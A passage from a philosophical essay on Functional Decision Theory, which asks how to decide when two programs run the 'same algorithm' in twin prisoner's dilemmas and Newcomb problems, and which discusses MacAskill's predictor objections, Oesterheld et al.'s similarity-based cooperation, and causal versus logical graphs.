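Let the agent be a program, A, that follows FDT and plays the twin prisoner's dilemma for the same payoffs as before (1,000,000 each for joint cooperation, 1,000 each for joint defection, 1,001,000 for a lone defector). Both players receive the same file, which sets out the payoffs and the code of both programs. A meets four opponents in turn:

- an exact copy of A;
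- a rewritten copy, which considers the options in the opposite order but always reaches the same choice as A;
- a near copy, which has one extra line that makes it choose coffee where A would choose tea, and is otherwise identical;
- a constant cooperator, which cooperates in every game, whatever the payoffs and whoever the opponent.

The table shows when A would find a link if FDT linked only programs that met the given standard. The last column gives the choice that FDT's defenders would want.

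| Opponent | Same text | Same steps | Same function | Same output here | Desired choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact copy | link | link | link | link | cooperate |
| rewritten copy | no link | no link | link | link | cooperate |
| near copy | no link | no link | no link | link | cooperate |
| constant cooperator | no link | no link | no link | link, if A cooperates | defect |

Where A finds no link, it treats the opponent's choice as fixed, so defecting comes out ahead by 1,000, as under CDT. The near copy reasons the same way about A and also defects. Because of a line about coffee, both players then get 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. Under the strict standards, A has no link to the rewritten copy either, though "same steps" would still have linked them if the programmer had only renamed some variables. A participant in one online discussion uses "Self-FDT" for a version of the theory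 that reliably cooperates only with exact copies of its own code, and regards it as unsolved which other agents are close enough.

If the standard is the same output in this case, the near copy still counts as the same as A, but so does the constant cooperator. If A cooperates, the two outputs match, so A supposes that its opponent would have defected if A had. A then compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and concludes that it should cooperate. But the constant cooperator would have cooperated whatever A did, so A has given up 1,000. If A defects, the outputs differ, so A treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own, and defecting looks right. So whichever choice A makes seems justified, and the standard gives no verdict until A has chosen. The paradox in the June 2026 essay, about the player who had been psychologically identical until now, arose in much the same way.

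None of the four standards gives the desired choice against every opponent. One repair is to require matching outputs over a family of relevant problems, such as all games of this form with any payoffs. The near copy would pass this test, and the constant cooperator would fail it if the family included a game in which A defects. But someone has to choose the family. If it contains only the present game, the test is equivalent to "same output here", and if it contains every problem, the test is equivalent to "same function".

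Another repair lets the link come in degrees. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two players whose decision functions are merely similar, so that their choices are 80% correlated. When one player sets its function to "cooperate", its opponent cooperates with probability 0.8 and defects with probability 0.2. With the payoffs above, this gives:

- cooperate: 0.8 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800,000
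- defect: 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,001,000 = 201,000

So a fairly loose resemblance would be enough for cooperation. It is unclear, though, what the 80% means. Two deterministic programs either agree on a given game or they don't, so the figure might be the share of games on which they agree. But if A cooperates in 80% of its games, a program that always cooperates also agrees with A in exactly 80% of them, even though it never defects when A does. FDT ignores the correlation between smoking and cancer because it is merely statistical, so it needs some reason other than a percentage to treat this correlation differently.

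### The case against a general notion of "same algorithm"

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no equivalence relation on programs captures the ordinary notion of an algorithm. That notion perhaps has the right level of detail, since it ignores trivial rewriting but still distinguishes programs that work in different ways. The logician Richard Shore had asked for such a relation to make the notion precise. It would sort programs into separate groups, one for each algorithm. The paper considers only programs that proceed by small steps without randomness or outside interaction. This restriction strengthens its case, because a relation that worked for all programs would have to work for these.

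They first point out that competent people disagree about when two procedures are the same algorithm. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two numbers. The modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over. Dividing 100 by 8 leaves 4, and dividing 8 by 4 leaves 0, so the answer is 4. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which here takes thirteen subtractions. A child who can subtract but not divide could carry out only the second version, yet mathematicians call both Euclid's algorithm. The level of description also matters. On a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, the natural way to divide numbers written as rows of strokes is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions may become the same program.

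People also compare algorithms for different purposes. A phone programmer may count two programs as different algorithms because one needs much more memory, while someone with a large computer would consider that a detail. A mathematician who wants to use an algorithm in a proof may care only about the idea behind it. Blass and colleagues conclude that any worthwhile notion of sameness will suit some purposes and not others.

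Their most damaging argument applies even to one person with one purpose. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by dividing the stack into small piles, sorting each pile by insertion, and merging the piles in pairs. This is mergesort if each pile holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single pile holds them all. Increasing the pile size a little at a time turns mergesort into insertion sort, and no single increase seems to produce a new algorithm. But if sameness is an equivalence relation and each program is the same as the next, the first is the same as the last. One must therefore either call mergesort and insertion sort the same algorithm or draw a line at an arbitrary pile size.

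Each variable in an FDT graph stands for the output of one computation, and every process that runs that computation depends on that variable, so the graph needs separate groups of processes. The argument is therefore a serious problem for a version of FDT that links processes by algorithm. It isn't a problem for a version that links them by function, because computing the same function is a precise equivalence relation, and every program in the chain from mergesort to insertion sort computes the same function.

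A defender of the finer notion could reply that FDT's purpose is to find out which outputs would vary together, and that running time and memory don't matter for this unless there is a deadline or the machine is small. This reply removes some of the disagreements, but it cannot settle the case of the near copy. There the question is whether a small difference in code stops two outputs from varying together, and in FDT the answer was supposed to depend on whether the programs are the same.

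It might help to ask how far apart two programs are instead of whether they run the same algorithm. In *A metric on programs computing the same function*, Doubrovinski (2025) turns one program into another through a chain of transformations, each of which must preserve what every program computes, not just the one at hand. The complexity of a transformation is the length of the shortest program that performs it. Each chain is rated by its most complex step, and the distance between two programs is the lowest rating among the chains that connect them. Small steps therefore do not add up, so mergesort and insertion sort are no further apart than the widest gap between neighbours in Blass's chain.

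This deals with the chain but does little for FDT. Someone must still choose how great a distance is too great. Doubrovinski also defines the distance only between programs that compute the same function, so the distance between A and the near copy is undefined. He proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate the distances even roughly, not even one that could consult an oracle about which programs eventually stop.

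### What an agent can find out

"Same function" is the most precise of the serious candidates, but Rice's theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, implies that no program can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

No program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Given any program M, we can build a player T that, in game number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, defects if M has stopped by then, and cooperates otherwise. T always moves in a finite time, and it computes the same function as a player that always cooperates if and only if M never stops. A general test for sameness of function could therefore be used to tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

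Rice's theorem shows that no mechanical method can always determine whether two programs compute the same function, but there is still a fact about whether they do. M either eventually halts or runs forever, so T either computes the constant cooperator's function or does not. The theorem therefore does not support MacAskill's objection, which is that the relevant fact does not exist.

An agent can still recognise sameness in particular cases. A can identify an exact copy by comparing the text, and a proof can sometimes establish that two quite different programs always agree. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) also points out that, when the set of possible inputs is finite, one can check whether two programs agree by comparing their outputs one by one. But if a description of a decision problem can be 1,000 binary digits long, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ descriptions to try,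 which is far too many in practice. A cannot compare outputs on just the present game either, because it is still working out its own.

So the agent will often be uncertain, but in the twin dilemma it can afford to be. Let *c* be A's probability that its opponent computes the same function, and suppose that otherwise the opponent's choice does not depend on A's. If the functions are the same, cooperating is better by 999,000. If they differ, defecting is better by 1,000. A should cooperate whenever

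*c* × 999,000 > (1 − *c*) × 1,000,

which means whenever *c* is greater than 0.001. The threshold is so low because unrelated opponents cost A only 1,000. In the model with 80% correlation, by contrast, an opponent that fails to match A does the opposite, and A should cooperate only if the correlation exceeds 50.05%.

### Which function is the agent's own?

To compare itself with other programs, the agent must also know which of its own functions to compare. The function might be FDT in general, which assigns the recommended act to every agent in every problem, FDT applied to this agent's beliefs and goals, or only the way this agent treats the present problem. The function's output is also open to choice. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, represents a decision algorithm as a function from a situation and an option to a value, and sets finer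 distinctions aside. On this representation, an agent that doubled all its values would compute a different function, though it would make the same choices.

The variable that the agent sets in Yudkowsky and Soares's equation suggests a narrow answer. Written in full, it is FDT(P, G, *x*), the output of FDT for exactly these inputs, where P reflects the agent's beliefs and goals and *x* is what she has observed. Taken literally, this is too narrow even for twins. If one twin's room has green walls and the other's has white walls, the twins have different beliefs, so their choices are the values of two different variables.

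The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, reads FDT much more broadly. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he objects that an agent who follows the theory supposes that FDT in general recommends an act, not merely that she is disposed to choose it. In his example, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that a child would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would quite probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have a child.

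Suppose, for illustration, that a childless life is worth 100, a miserable one 60 and never existing 0, and that a recommendation against procreating would have meant a 50% chance that he never existed. Under FDT, procreating is then worth 60 and refraining is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. A follower of CDT in the same position refrains and gets 100, since he already exists. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have a much worse life in this case.

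A commenter on Schwarz's criticisms replied that the story contradicts itself. Each father must have procreated for the same reason as his son, going back to an ancestor who had no such reason. That ancestor would not have procreated, so none of his descendants would exist. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between father and son to be only probable, which makes the situation possible.

He is right about that, but the regress still shows how much depends on the words "exactly the same choice". The first follower of FDT in the family had a father who did not follow it, so FDT recommends that he not have children. If he has a son anyway, by some lapse, the son faces a different problem from his father's. If each problem has its own variable, what the son supposes about his own problem doesn't change his father's choice, so FDT recommends that he refrain too. The same holds for every later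 generation that knows the family history. Schwarz's verdict requires either that descendants don't know where they stand in the line or that problems are classified coarsely enough for neighbouring ones to count as the same.

Suppose that FDT in fact returns B for a problem P and B′ for a different problem P′. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT had returned A for P may still assume that it returns B′ for P′. If she may not, he warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem.

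For example, an agent chooses between a white envelope that holds $10 and a grey one that is empty. Her sister, who also follows FDT, chooses between a white envelope that is empty and a grey one that holds $1,000. The agent cares equally about both payoffs. If she can hold her sister's choice fixed, she takes the white envelope. If supposing that she chooses white means supposing that her sister does too, white yields a total of $10 and grey yields $1,000, so she takes her own grey envelope, which is empty.

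Yudkowsky and Soares hold the other outputs fixed in their examples. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B if she predicts that the agent would take only B after seeing that it is full. Their graph has one variable for what FDT returns when B is full and another for what it returns when B is empty. When they set the first, they leave the probabilities for the second unchanged. They do the same with the two variables in the smoking lesion problem. This avoids the absurdity with the envelopes, but it also means that setting the output of one of the twins with different walls leaves the probabilities for the other's output unchanged, unless the graph has arrows between their variables. The equation allows such arrows but gives no rule for drawing them.

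Kocurek distinguishes two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm". It can refer to one fixed function, or to whatever algorithm the agent happens to use. On the second reading, someone who imagines refraining from having a child imagines that he is the kind of person who refrains. His father's algorithm need not have been any different, so Procreation is no longer a problem. A predictor who studied the agent would still have made a different prediction, and Kocurek thinks that this reading preserves FDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem. The reading gives less support for cooperation between twins, because if someone built the agent's twin independently, as with the calculators on opposite sides of the universe, changing which algorithm the agent uses does not seem to change which one the twin uses.

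### A small algorithm inside a larger one

One of FDT's originators proposed another way to decide how finely to distinguish algorithms, in notes from 2022 on whether people can control the past. He distinguishes a whole person from the much smaller decision algorithm that the person runs. An exact duplicate of someone's mind would draw the same odd picture if asked for one. Few other creatures would, but many might make the same choice in a simple game, and he thinks this is enough for rational cooperation. Likewise, a predictor may easily foresee whether someone will take one box without having any idea what she will draw.

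His example is a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best if both hunt a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. Both players recognise the game, do the same short calculation and reach the same conclusion. On his account, neither player controls the other, and the calculation they share governs both. People who are undecided about Newcomb's problem may draw on far more of their personality and on arguments they have just heard, so their decision algorithm is larger and fewer others share it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly extends the case of identical copies to learning agents that share "similar functional subroutines", and lets an agent include hypotheses about such similarities in its model of the world.

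This improves on the four standards. The near copy shares the part of A that deals with the dilemma, and its taste for coffee is irrelevant. The grain can also vary from agent to agent for a good reason, because we can test which details a choice depends on by changing them. If A would make the same choice whatever colour it believed its room to be, that belief is not part of the relevant input, and the twins whose walls differ in colour can share an algorithm after all.

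But comparing parts of programs requires a standard of sameness, just as comparing whole programs does. The rewritten copy considers the options in the opposite order, so it shares the relevant part of A only if we compare functions rather than steps. There are also many ways to pick out a part. For example, A's last instruction when it cooperates is "return cooperate", and the constant cooperator has that instruction too.

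Two calculations can share a step without their outputs being linked, even when it is clear what the shared step is. The notes describe one person who uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and another who later checks whether 1331 is prime, which includes the same step. The first calculation returns "no". The second returns "not prime", but only because 1331 is 11 × 11 × 11. If the second had returned "prime", we would naturally suppose that 11 did not divide the number and that the step about 7 came out the same. A shared step links two results only if a different result in the longer calculation would have come from a difference in that step.

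The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A meets a trusting program, which cooperates whenever mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection and never looks at its opponent's code. A makes the same comparison of payoffs, then checks whether its opponent's choice is linked to its own. If A imagines defecting because the comparison came out differently, the trusting program defects too, so A should cooperate. If A imagines defecting because the check came out differently, the trusting program still cooperates, so A should defect and collect 1,001,000. The two programs share the comparison in either case, but A must still decide which of its own steps to imagine coming out differently.

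## Predictors that do not run the agent's algorithm

All these standards of sameness compare one program with another, but some predictors have no program that resembles the agent's. MacAskill describes three that he says do nothing like running the agent's algorithm. One has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Another knows how the agent behaved in the past. A third has painted the transparent box green, because green is the agent's favourite colour and she will struggle not to pick it up. Such predictors can still create a Newcomb problem, since with the usual payoffs they only need to be right slightly more than half the time.

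MacAskill thinks these cases leave FDT's defenders with two unattractive options. They can treat the match between prediction and choice as mere correlation, like the link between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem, in which case FDT recommends taking both boxes. He believes most ways of predicting people are of this kind, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for FDT. Relaxing the theory to cover similar algorithms wouldn't help, because a predictor may know nothing about the agent except that she is Scottish. Alternatively, FDT's defenders can say that the prediction subjunctively depends on her decision anyway. But nobody can check this without an account of subjunctive dependence, and until there is one, MacAskill regards FDT as a "promissory note" and not yet a new decision theory.

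### Nationality, past behaviour and colour

Two-boxing against the nationality predictor is easier to defend than MacAskill suggests. Suppose 100 Scots and 100 English people play, and the predictor fills box B for every Scot and nobody else.

| Nationality | Choice | Number of people | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish | one box | 80 | $1,000,000 |
| Scottish | two boxes | 20 | $1,001,000 |
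| English | one box | 20 | $0 |
| English | two boxes | 80 | $1,000 |

The predictor is right about 160 of the 200 players, or 80%. Within each nationality, two-boxers receive exactly $1,000 more on average than one-boxers. Across all players, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, but only because most one-boxers are Scots.

A player who knows her own nationality and the predictor's method learns nothing about box B from her choice. One commenter on MacAskill's critique pointed out that even EDT might recommend two boxes here, since an English one-boxer has no chance of finding the million. If so, CDT, EDT and FDT all agree, and the case is hard to count against FDT in particular.

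Yudkowsky and Soares used a thought experiment about binding promises to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion, and it supports the same verdict here. By this test, nationality resembles the lesion. A follower of CDT would not promise to take one box before meeting the nationality predictor, because the promise would not make her Scottish.

The case is less clear when the predictor has a record of what the agent did in an earlier Newcomb problem. The record doesn't compute anything, but it shows what her decision function returned then, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow a predictor's representation of the agent to consist of notes on paper. If one variable in the graph stands for both her earlier and her present choice, supposing a different output now means supposing a different record, and FDT recommends taking one box. If each choice has its own variable, with no arrow between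 them, FDT recommends taking both. Read literally, the equation gives two variables, since the agent has new memories and so different inputs. MacAskill's objection has force here because the description of the case doesn't determine which graph to use.

The green box case resembles the nationality case if the predictor guessed the agent's favourite colour from her clothes, because her clothes would have been the same whatever she decided about the box. It resembles the case of the earlier record if the predictor has watched her give in to green things before. If the colour makes her reach for the box whatever she decides, her decision function does not control her hand, and no decision theory can guide her action.

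### Whether FDT should accept two-boxing

Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could recommend taking both boxes in such cases. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation or some other method. This is true of the argument that one-boxers end up richer, but less true of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which appeals to a predictor who builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about her behaviour.

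Demski also distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on her decision function. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is functional but not evidential, because an agent who can see the million learns nothing more about it from her choice. He expects that some problems are evidential but not functional, and that FDT's proponents would prefer to two-box in those. He still sympathizes with MacAskill's concern and thinks FDT two-boxes more often than we would like. He treats the awkward cases as ones that a future account of dependence must handle.

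Demski also argues that even a prediction based on nationality may depend somewhat on the agent's choice. Suppose the agent is a Scot who two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she imagines choosing one box, she may have to imagine the tale's other readers doing so as well. Demski notes that a change among 10% of Scots may be too small to alter the prediction.

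Whether it is too small depends on how the predictor uses her knowledge of Scots. If 65% of them one-box as things are, 75% would on the agent's supposition, and a predictor who goes by the majority would fill the box either way. The agent should then take both boxes. If the figures were 45% and 55%, the prediction would change and the agent should take only one. If the predictor instead filled the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, the agent's one-boxing would be worth an extra 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000, far more than the 1,000 the agent would give up.

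Another commenter, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, proposed a simpler rule. The agent should take one box if the predictor relies on features that she can control by deciding, and two boxes if it relies on features that she can't, such as nationality. On this view, simulation is just one realistic way to make a prediction depend on a decision, and the hard part is turning the description of a problem into a graph. The rule handles the clear cases well, but it does not replace an account of subjunctive dependence. An agent cannot *causally* control a prediction made yesterday, and such an account would have to explain the other kind of control.

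### Two series of cases

MacAskill also uses two series of cases to argue that there is no sharp line between statistical regularities and predictions, so a theory that treats them very differently will have implausible discontinuities.

The first begins with a physical process S that, like the lesion, tends both to make the agent one-box and to put money in the opaque box. If no predictor is involved, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another person looks at S and puts the million in the box if she sees that S will make the agent one-box. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT will now want to take one box, since somebody is making a prediction, but he finds it arbitrary that involving a person should matter so much. In intermediate cases, the person understands only part of what she is doing, or none of it. As her understanding increases, FDT would at some point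 suddenly switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one.

In the second series, S itself gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, with no separate onlooker, until it closely resembles a predictor making predictions. FDT recommends taking two boxes at the start of the series and one at the end, so at some point a tiny change in S's physical make-up must reverse FDT's recommendation, which MacAskill finds very hard to believe.

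FDT probably does not switch where MacAskill says it does in the first series. The commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* objected that S comes before the decision in the simplest graph of the case, so FDT would recommend one box only if S depended on the decision. If the onlooker just checks for S and fills the box when she finds it, the money depends on S alone, and that would not change if she understood her job better.

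But the onlooker could do more than check for S. She could start with a rule of thumb, add exceptions for people with unusual beliefs, and eventually follow the agent's reasoning line by line. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* proposed an intermediate predictor, who deduces the agent's choice by carefully analysing her brain, without ever running a simulation. The commenter thought that FDT would give the same advice as it does against a simulator. So MacAskill can still construct a gradual series, provided that each step brings more of the agent's reasoning into the prediction. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) covers a similar range, from predictions based on nationality to full simulation, and the verdict of its version of FDT changes more than once along that range.

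### Thresholds and uncertainty

Demski was puzzled by the objection, because every theory that maximises expected utility has abrupt changes in what it recommends. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, the second is better, but a very small change in the problem can make the first better. Similarly, when an agent is unsure which of two causal structures she faces, a slight change in the odds can reverse CDT's recommendation. Demski suspected that discontinuity was not what really bothered MacAskill about FDT, because if it were, CDT and EDT would seem just as implausible to him. Other commenters gave everyday examples, such as a traveller who changes hotels when one becomes slightly more expensive than the other.

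The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem when the agent is unsure about the predictor. Suppose that the predictor simulates her perfectly with probability *r*. Otherwise the predictor ignores her decision and fills box B with some fixed probability *q*. For a follower of FDT, the options are worth:

- one box: *r* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × *q* × 1,000,000
- two boxes: *r* × 1,000 + (1 − *r*) × (*q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000)

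The terms containing *q* cancel when we subtract the second line from the first, which leaves one-boxing ahead by

1,000,000 × *r* − 1,000.

One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value when *r* exceeds 0.001, whatever *q* is. Its expected value is 100 less than two-boxing's at *r* = 0.0009 and 100 more at *r* = 0.0011. The recommendation changes abruptly at the threshold, but the two expected values change smoothly and are almost equal near it, so an agent who chose wrongly there would lose very little in expectation.

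If the predictor tosses a fair coin whenever she doesn't simulate the agent, her accuracy at *r* = 0.001 is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005, the threshold from the original Newcomb calculation. But a predictor's accuracy doesn't determine how much her predictions depend on the agent's decision function. A predictor who simulates one agent in a hundred and tosses a coin for the rest is right only 50.5% of the time, yet FDT recommends one-boxing against her, with an advantage of 9,000. A predictor who went by nationality could be right 99% of the time without her predictions depending on anyone's decision function.

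The low threshold also weakens MacAskill's claim that FDT recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. People who meet a successful predictor usually don't know how the predictor works. If an agent thinks there is even a 1% chance that the predictor has modelled her accurately, and otherwise regards the prediction as independent of her decision, FDT recommends taking one box. It recommends two-boxing only if she is almost certain that the predictor relies on something like nationality.

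### When every physical fact is known

Demski's reply works when the agent doesn't know whether a simulation took place. But MacAskill's second series can be described so that the agent has all information of that sort. Suppose she has a complete blueprint of S, knows what every component does, and knows that S lies somewhere between a lesion and a predictor. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that S's result has matched people's choices in every case so far. The only open question is whether that result depends on her decision function in the sense FDT requires.

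If her graph has the arrow, she compares 1,000,000 for one box with 1,000 for two, so one-boxing is better by 999,000. Without the arrow, it is worse by 1,000. If the arrow appears when an engineer adds one more component to S, the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −1,000 to 999,000. In the hotel choice, by contrast, the traveller switches because gradual price changes have made the other hotel cheaper. Demski's reply therefore answers the objection about uncertainty but not the one about borderline cases.

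The agent might try to turn the second problem into the first by assigning a probability to each graph. She would then one-box whenever she gave the arrow a probability above 0.001, which would move the switch close to the lesion end of the series. This is reasonable if there is a fact about dependence that she does not know, just as some philosophers think there is an exact but unknowable number of grains at which a collection of sand becomes a heap. But MacAskill denies there is such a fact. If he is right, it is unclear what she is assigning a probability to, and two agents with the same blueprint could assign different probabilities without either making a mistake.

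CDT handles a gradual series of this sort better. Suppose someone slowly frays the wire between a switch and a lamp. The chance that pressing the switch lights the lamp falls gradually, and so does the value of pressing it. A follower of CDT can use that chance even if she isn't sure whether a very weak connection counts as a cause.

FDT could do the same if dependence came in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares hint at this when they remark that an imperfect model weakens the interdependence. Let *d* be the amount by which the probability that B is full would rise if the agent's function returned "one box" instead of "two boxes". The expected value of one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by 1,000,000 × *d* − 1,000. If *d* increases gradually along the series, the expected values also change gradually.

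The recommendation then depends on what determines *d*. It cannot just be the observed correlation. In the example with 100 Scots and 100 English players, B was full for 80% of one-boxers and 20% of two-boxers, so *d* would be 0.6. Everybody would then be advised to take one box, including players who know that their nationality has already determined whether B is full. By the same rule, the agent in the smoking lesion problem should not smoke. A natural alternative is to base *d* on how similar the predictor's process is to the agent's.

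### Similarity as a matter of degree

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) gives a precise model of graded similarity for the prisoner's dilemma, not Newcomb's problem. Two people, called principals, each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Before playing, each policy receives a single number that indicates how different the two policies are, but it has no access to the other policy's code.

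The payoffs depend on a number *G* greater than 1. Both players get *G* if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *G* + 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The twin prisoner's dilemma is the case where *G* is 1,000, with payoffs in thousands of dollars.

In the simplest version, each principal chooses only a threshold. Her policy cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than the threshold, and defects otherwise. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each player. If the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, each policy receives 1/4 plus noise, so the first cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

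Now suppose that both principals choose a threshold of 1. The reported difference never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate and each principal gets *G*. If one of them lowers her threshold by a small amount *δ*, she also makes the policies less similar. Her own policy now cooperates with probability 1 − 2*δ*, because its threshold is lower and the reported difference is larger. The other policy cooperates with probability 1 − *δ*. The other policy's cooperation is worth *G* to her and her own defection is worth 1, so her expected payoff is

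*G* × (1 − *δ*) + 2*δ* = *G* − (*G* − 2) × *δ*.

She gains nothing by lowering her threshold if *G* is at least 2. In the twin dilemma, lowering it would cost her 998*δ*, or $998,000 times *δ*. Raising it does not help either, because her opponent would then cooperate less often. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither principal can do better by changing her policy alone.

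Cooperation is not guaranteed, because there is also an equilibrium in which both principals choose thresholds so low that their policies always defect. If the noise has no upper limit, no equilibrium has both policies always cooperating. When *G* is 2 and the noise follows a bell curve, the thresholds must be equal and no higher than the curve's peak, so each policy cooperates at most half the time.

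The measure of difference matters even more. If it gives the same number for every pair of policies, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, as in the ordinary dilemma. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with a suitable measure, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure against a hostile opponent. When *G* is 2, for example, one player may always cooperate while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time. The measure in their proof gives a difference of 0 for this pair of policies and 1 if either principal submits a different one. It is a strange measure of similarity, because it gives 1 even when the first player's policy meets an exact copy of itself.

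A few further requirements rule out such measures: the measure must treat the two players alike, no policy may appear more similar to another policy than to its own copy, and a high reading must reveal little about the opponent. In symmetric games like this one, these requirements ensure that both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that is not Pareto-dominated by another equilibrium. They do not, however, single out one measure.

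In the model, the measure of difference between the players comes from outside. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a mediator who wants to help the players cooperate, or players who can see that the same code base produced both policies. They also tested the idea on neural networks in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, where the reported difference was the average distance between the two networks' outputs, plus noise. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies and to do well against random opponents reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, while networks without that training generally ended up defecting. Here too, the experimenters had to choose how to measure distance and which inputs to average over.

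The model also avoids the question that divides FDT from CDT. The principals are in an ordinary strategic situation, where a principal who lowers her threshold causes the other policy to receive a higher reading, so she can follow CDT and still submit a policy that cooperates with similar ones. Oesterheld and colleagues say that this change of perspective lets them avoid the philosophical issues that arise for the agent who must act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is in the position of the policy. The prediction has already been made, and she must decide whether similarity gives her a reason to choose one box even though her choice can no longer affect any reading.

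Similarity may not be the right quantity for her to measure. If she compared outputs, she would rate the simulation under the second engineer's manual as entirely unlike her, even though the money depended completely on her decision function. In MacAskill's second series, where no mediator supplies a number, she would have to choose a measure herself, and the point at which she switched from two boxes to one would depend on her choice.

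## Causal graphs compared with graphs of logical dependence

To apply FDT, an agent must represent her similarity to a predictor as arrows in a graph, however she measures it. CDT also requires a graph, and critics of FDT tend to assume that the causal graph is better defined. We can check this by drawing both graphs for the same problems and asking what would determine whether each arrow belongs.

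### Setting the act

A causal graph has a variable for each relevant feature of a situation and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It also specifies probabilities for the values of each variable, given the values of its direct causes. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem, the first variable is the agent's predisposition to take one box or two. One arrow runs from it to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the act and the contents of B together determine the payoff.

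To evaluate an act, the agent uses Pearl's do-operator, which represents an intervention. The operation do(act = one box) cuts the arrow from predisposition to act, sets the act to "one box" and recalculates whatever lies downstream of the act, which here is only the payoff. CDT recommends the act *a* that maximises

E(*V* | do(act = *a*), observations = *x*),

where *V* is the payoff and E stands for its expected value.

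Intervening on an act differs from learning about it. Suppose the agent is 30% confident that she is predisposed to take one box, and that people always act on their predispositions. If she learned that she would take one box, she could infer her predisposition, and her probability that B is full would be 0.99. An intervention tells her nothing about her predisposition, so

P(full | do(one box)) = 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.304.

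The figure for do(two boxes) is also 0.304, which is why the extra thousand decides the matter for CDT.

### Setting the function

FDT's graph for the problem has the same shape. A variable for the output of the agent's decision function replaces her predisposition, and she intervenes on that variable instead of on her act.

| Arrow | CDT's graph | FDT's graph |
|---|---|---|
| first variable to act | runs from predisposition; the intervention cuts it | runs from the decision function; remains |
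| first variable to prediction | runs from predisposition; remains, but the intervention has no effect on it | runs from the decision function; the intervention changes the prediction |
| prediction to box B | remains | remains |
| act and box B to payoff | remain | remain |

A follower of CDT can accept that a different predisposition would have led to a different prediction. In her own graph, do(predisposition = one-boxer) raises the probability that B is full to 0.99, so she would bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction if she could. But her predisposition at the time of the prediction is now in the past, and she does not think she is choosing it. FDT replaces the predisposition with the output of a function, which has no date. If she settles that output by deliberating, she can settle it today and still suppose that yesterday's prediction varies with it.

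### The same treatment for the lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares get CDT's graph for the smoking lesion by renaming the variables in its graph for Newcomb's problem. Predisposition becomes the lesion, the prediction becomes cancer, and an empty box becomes death. The arrows and probabilities stay the same, so intervening on the act does not change the chance of cancer, and CDT recommends smoking.

Renaming does not work for FDT because its graph needs the two variables described earlier, one for what the decision function returns given a taste for smoking and one for what it returns given a slight distaste for it.

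| Arrow | CDT's graph | FDT's graph |
|---|---|---|
| lesion to act | the intervention cuts it | remains; the lesion selects which output controls the act |
| lesion to cancer | remains | remains |
| decision function to act | no such variable | one arrow from each of the two outputs |
| decision function to cancer | no such variable | absent |

Two problems with the same causal graph and the same probabilities therefore have different FDT graphs, so an agent cannot derive the FDT graph from the causal graph alone. She also has to know that a predictor models her reasoning and a lesion does not. Some of that is causal information that these simple graphs omit. A more detailed causal graph could include a variable for the agent's reasoning, with an arrow to the prediction but none to the cancer. If adding detail were always enough, FDT would need only causal arrows.

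### Why the logical node was introduced

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) explains timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. It gives an example, adapted from Yudkowsky, in which more causal detail does not help.

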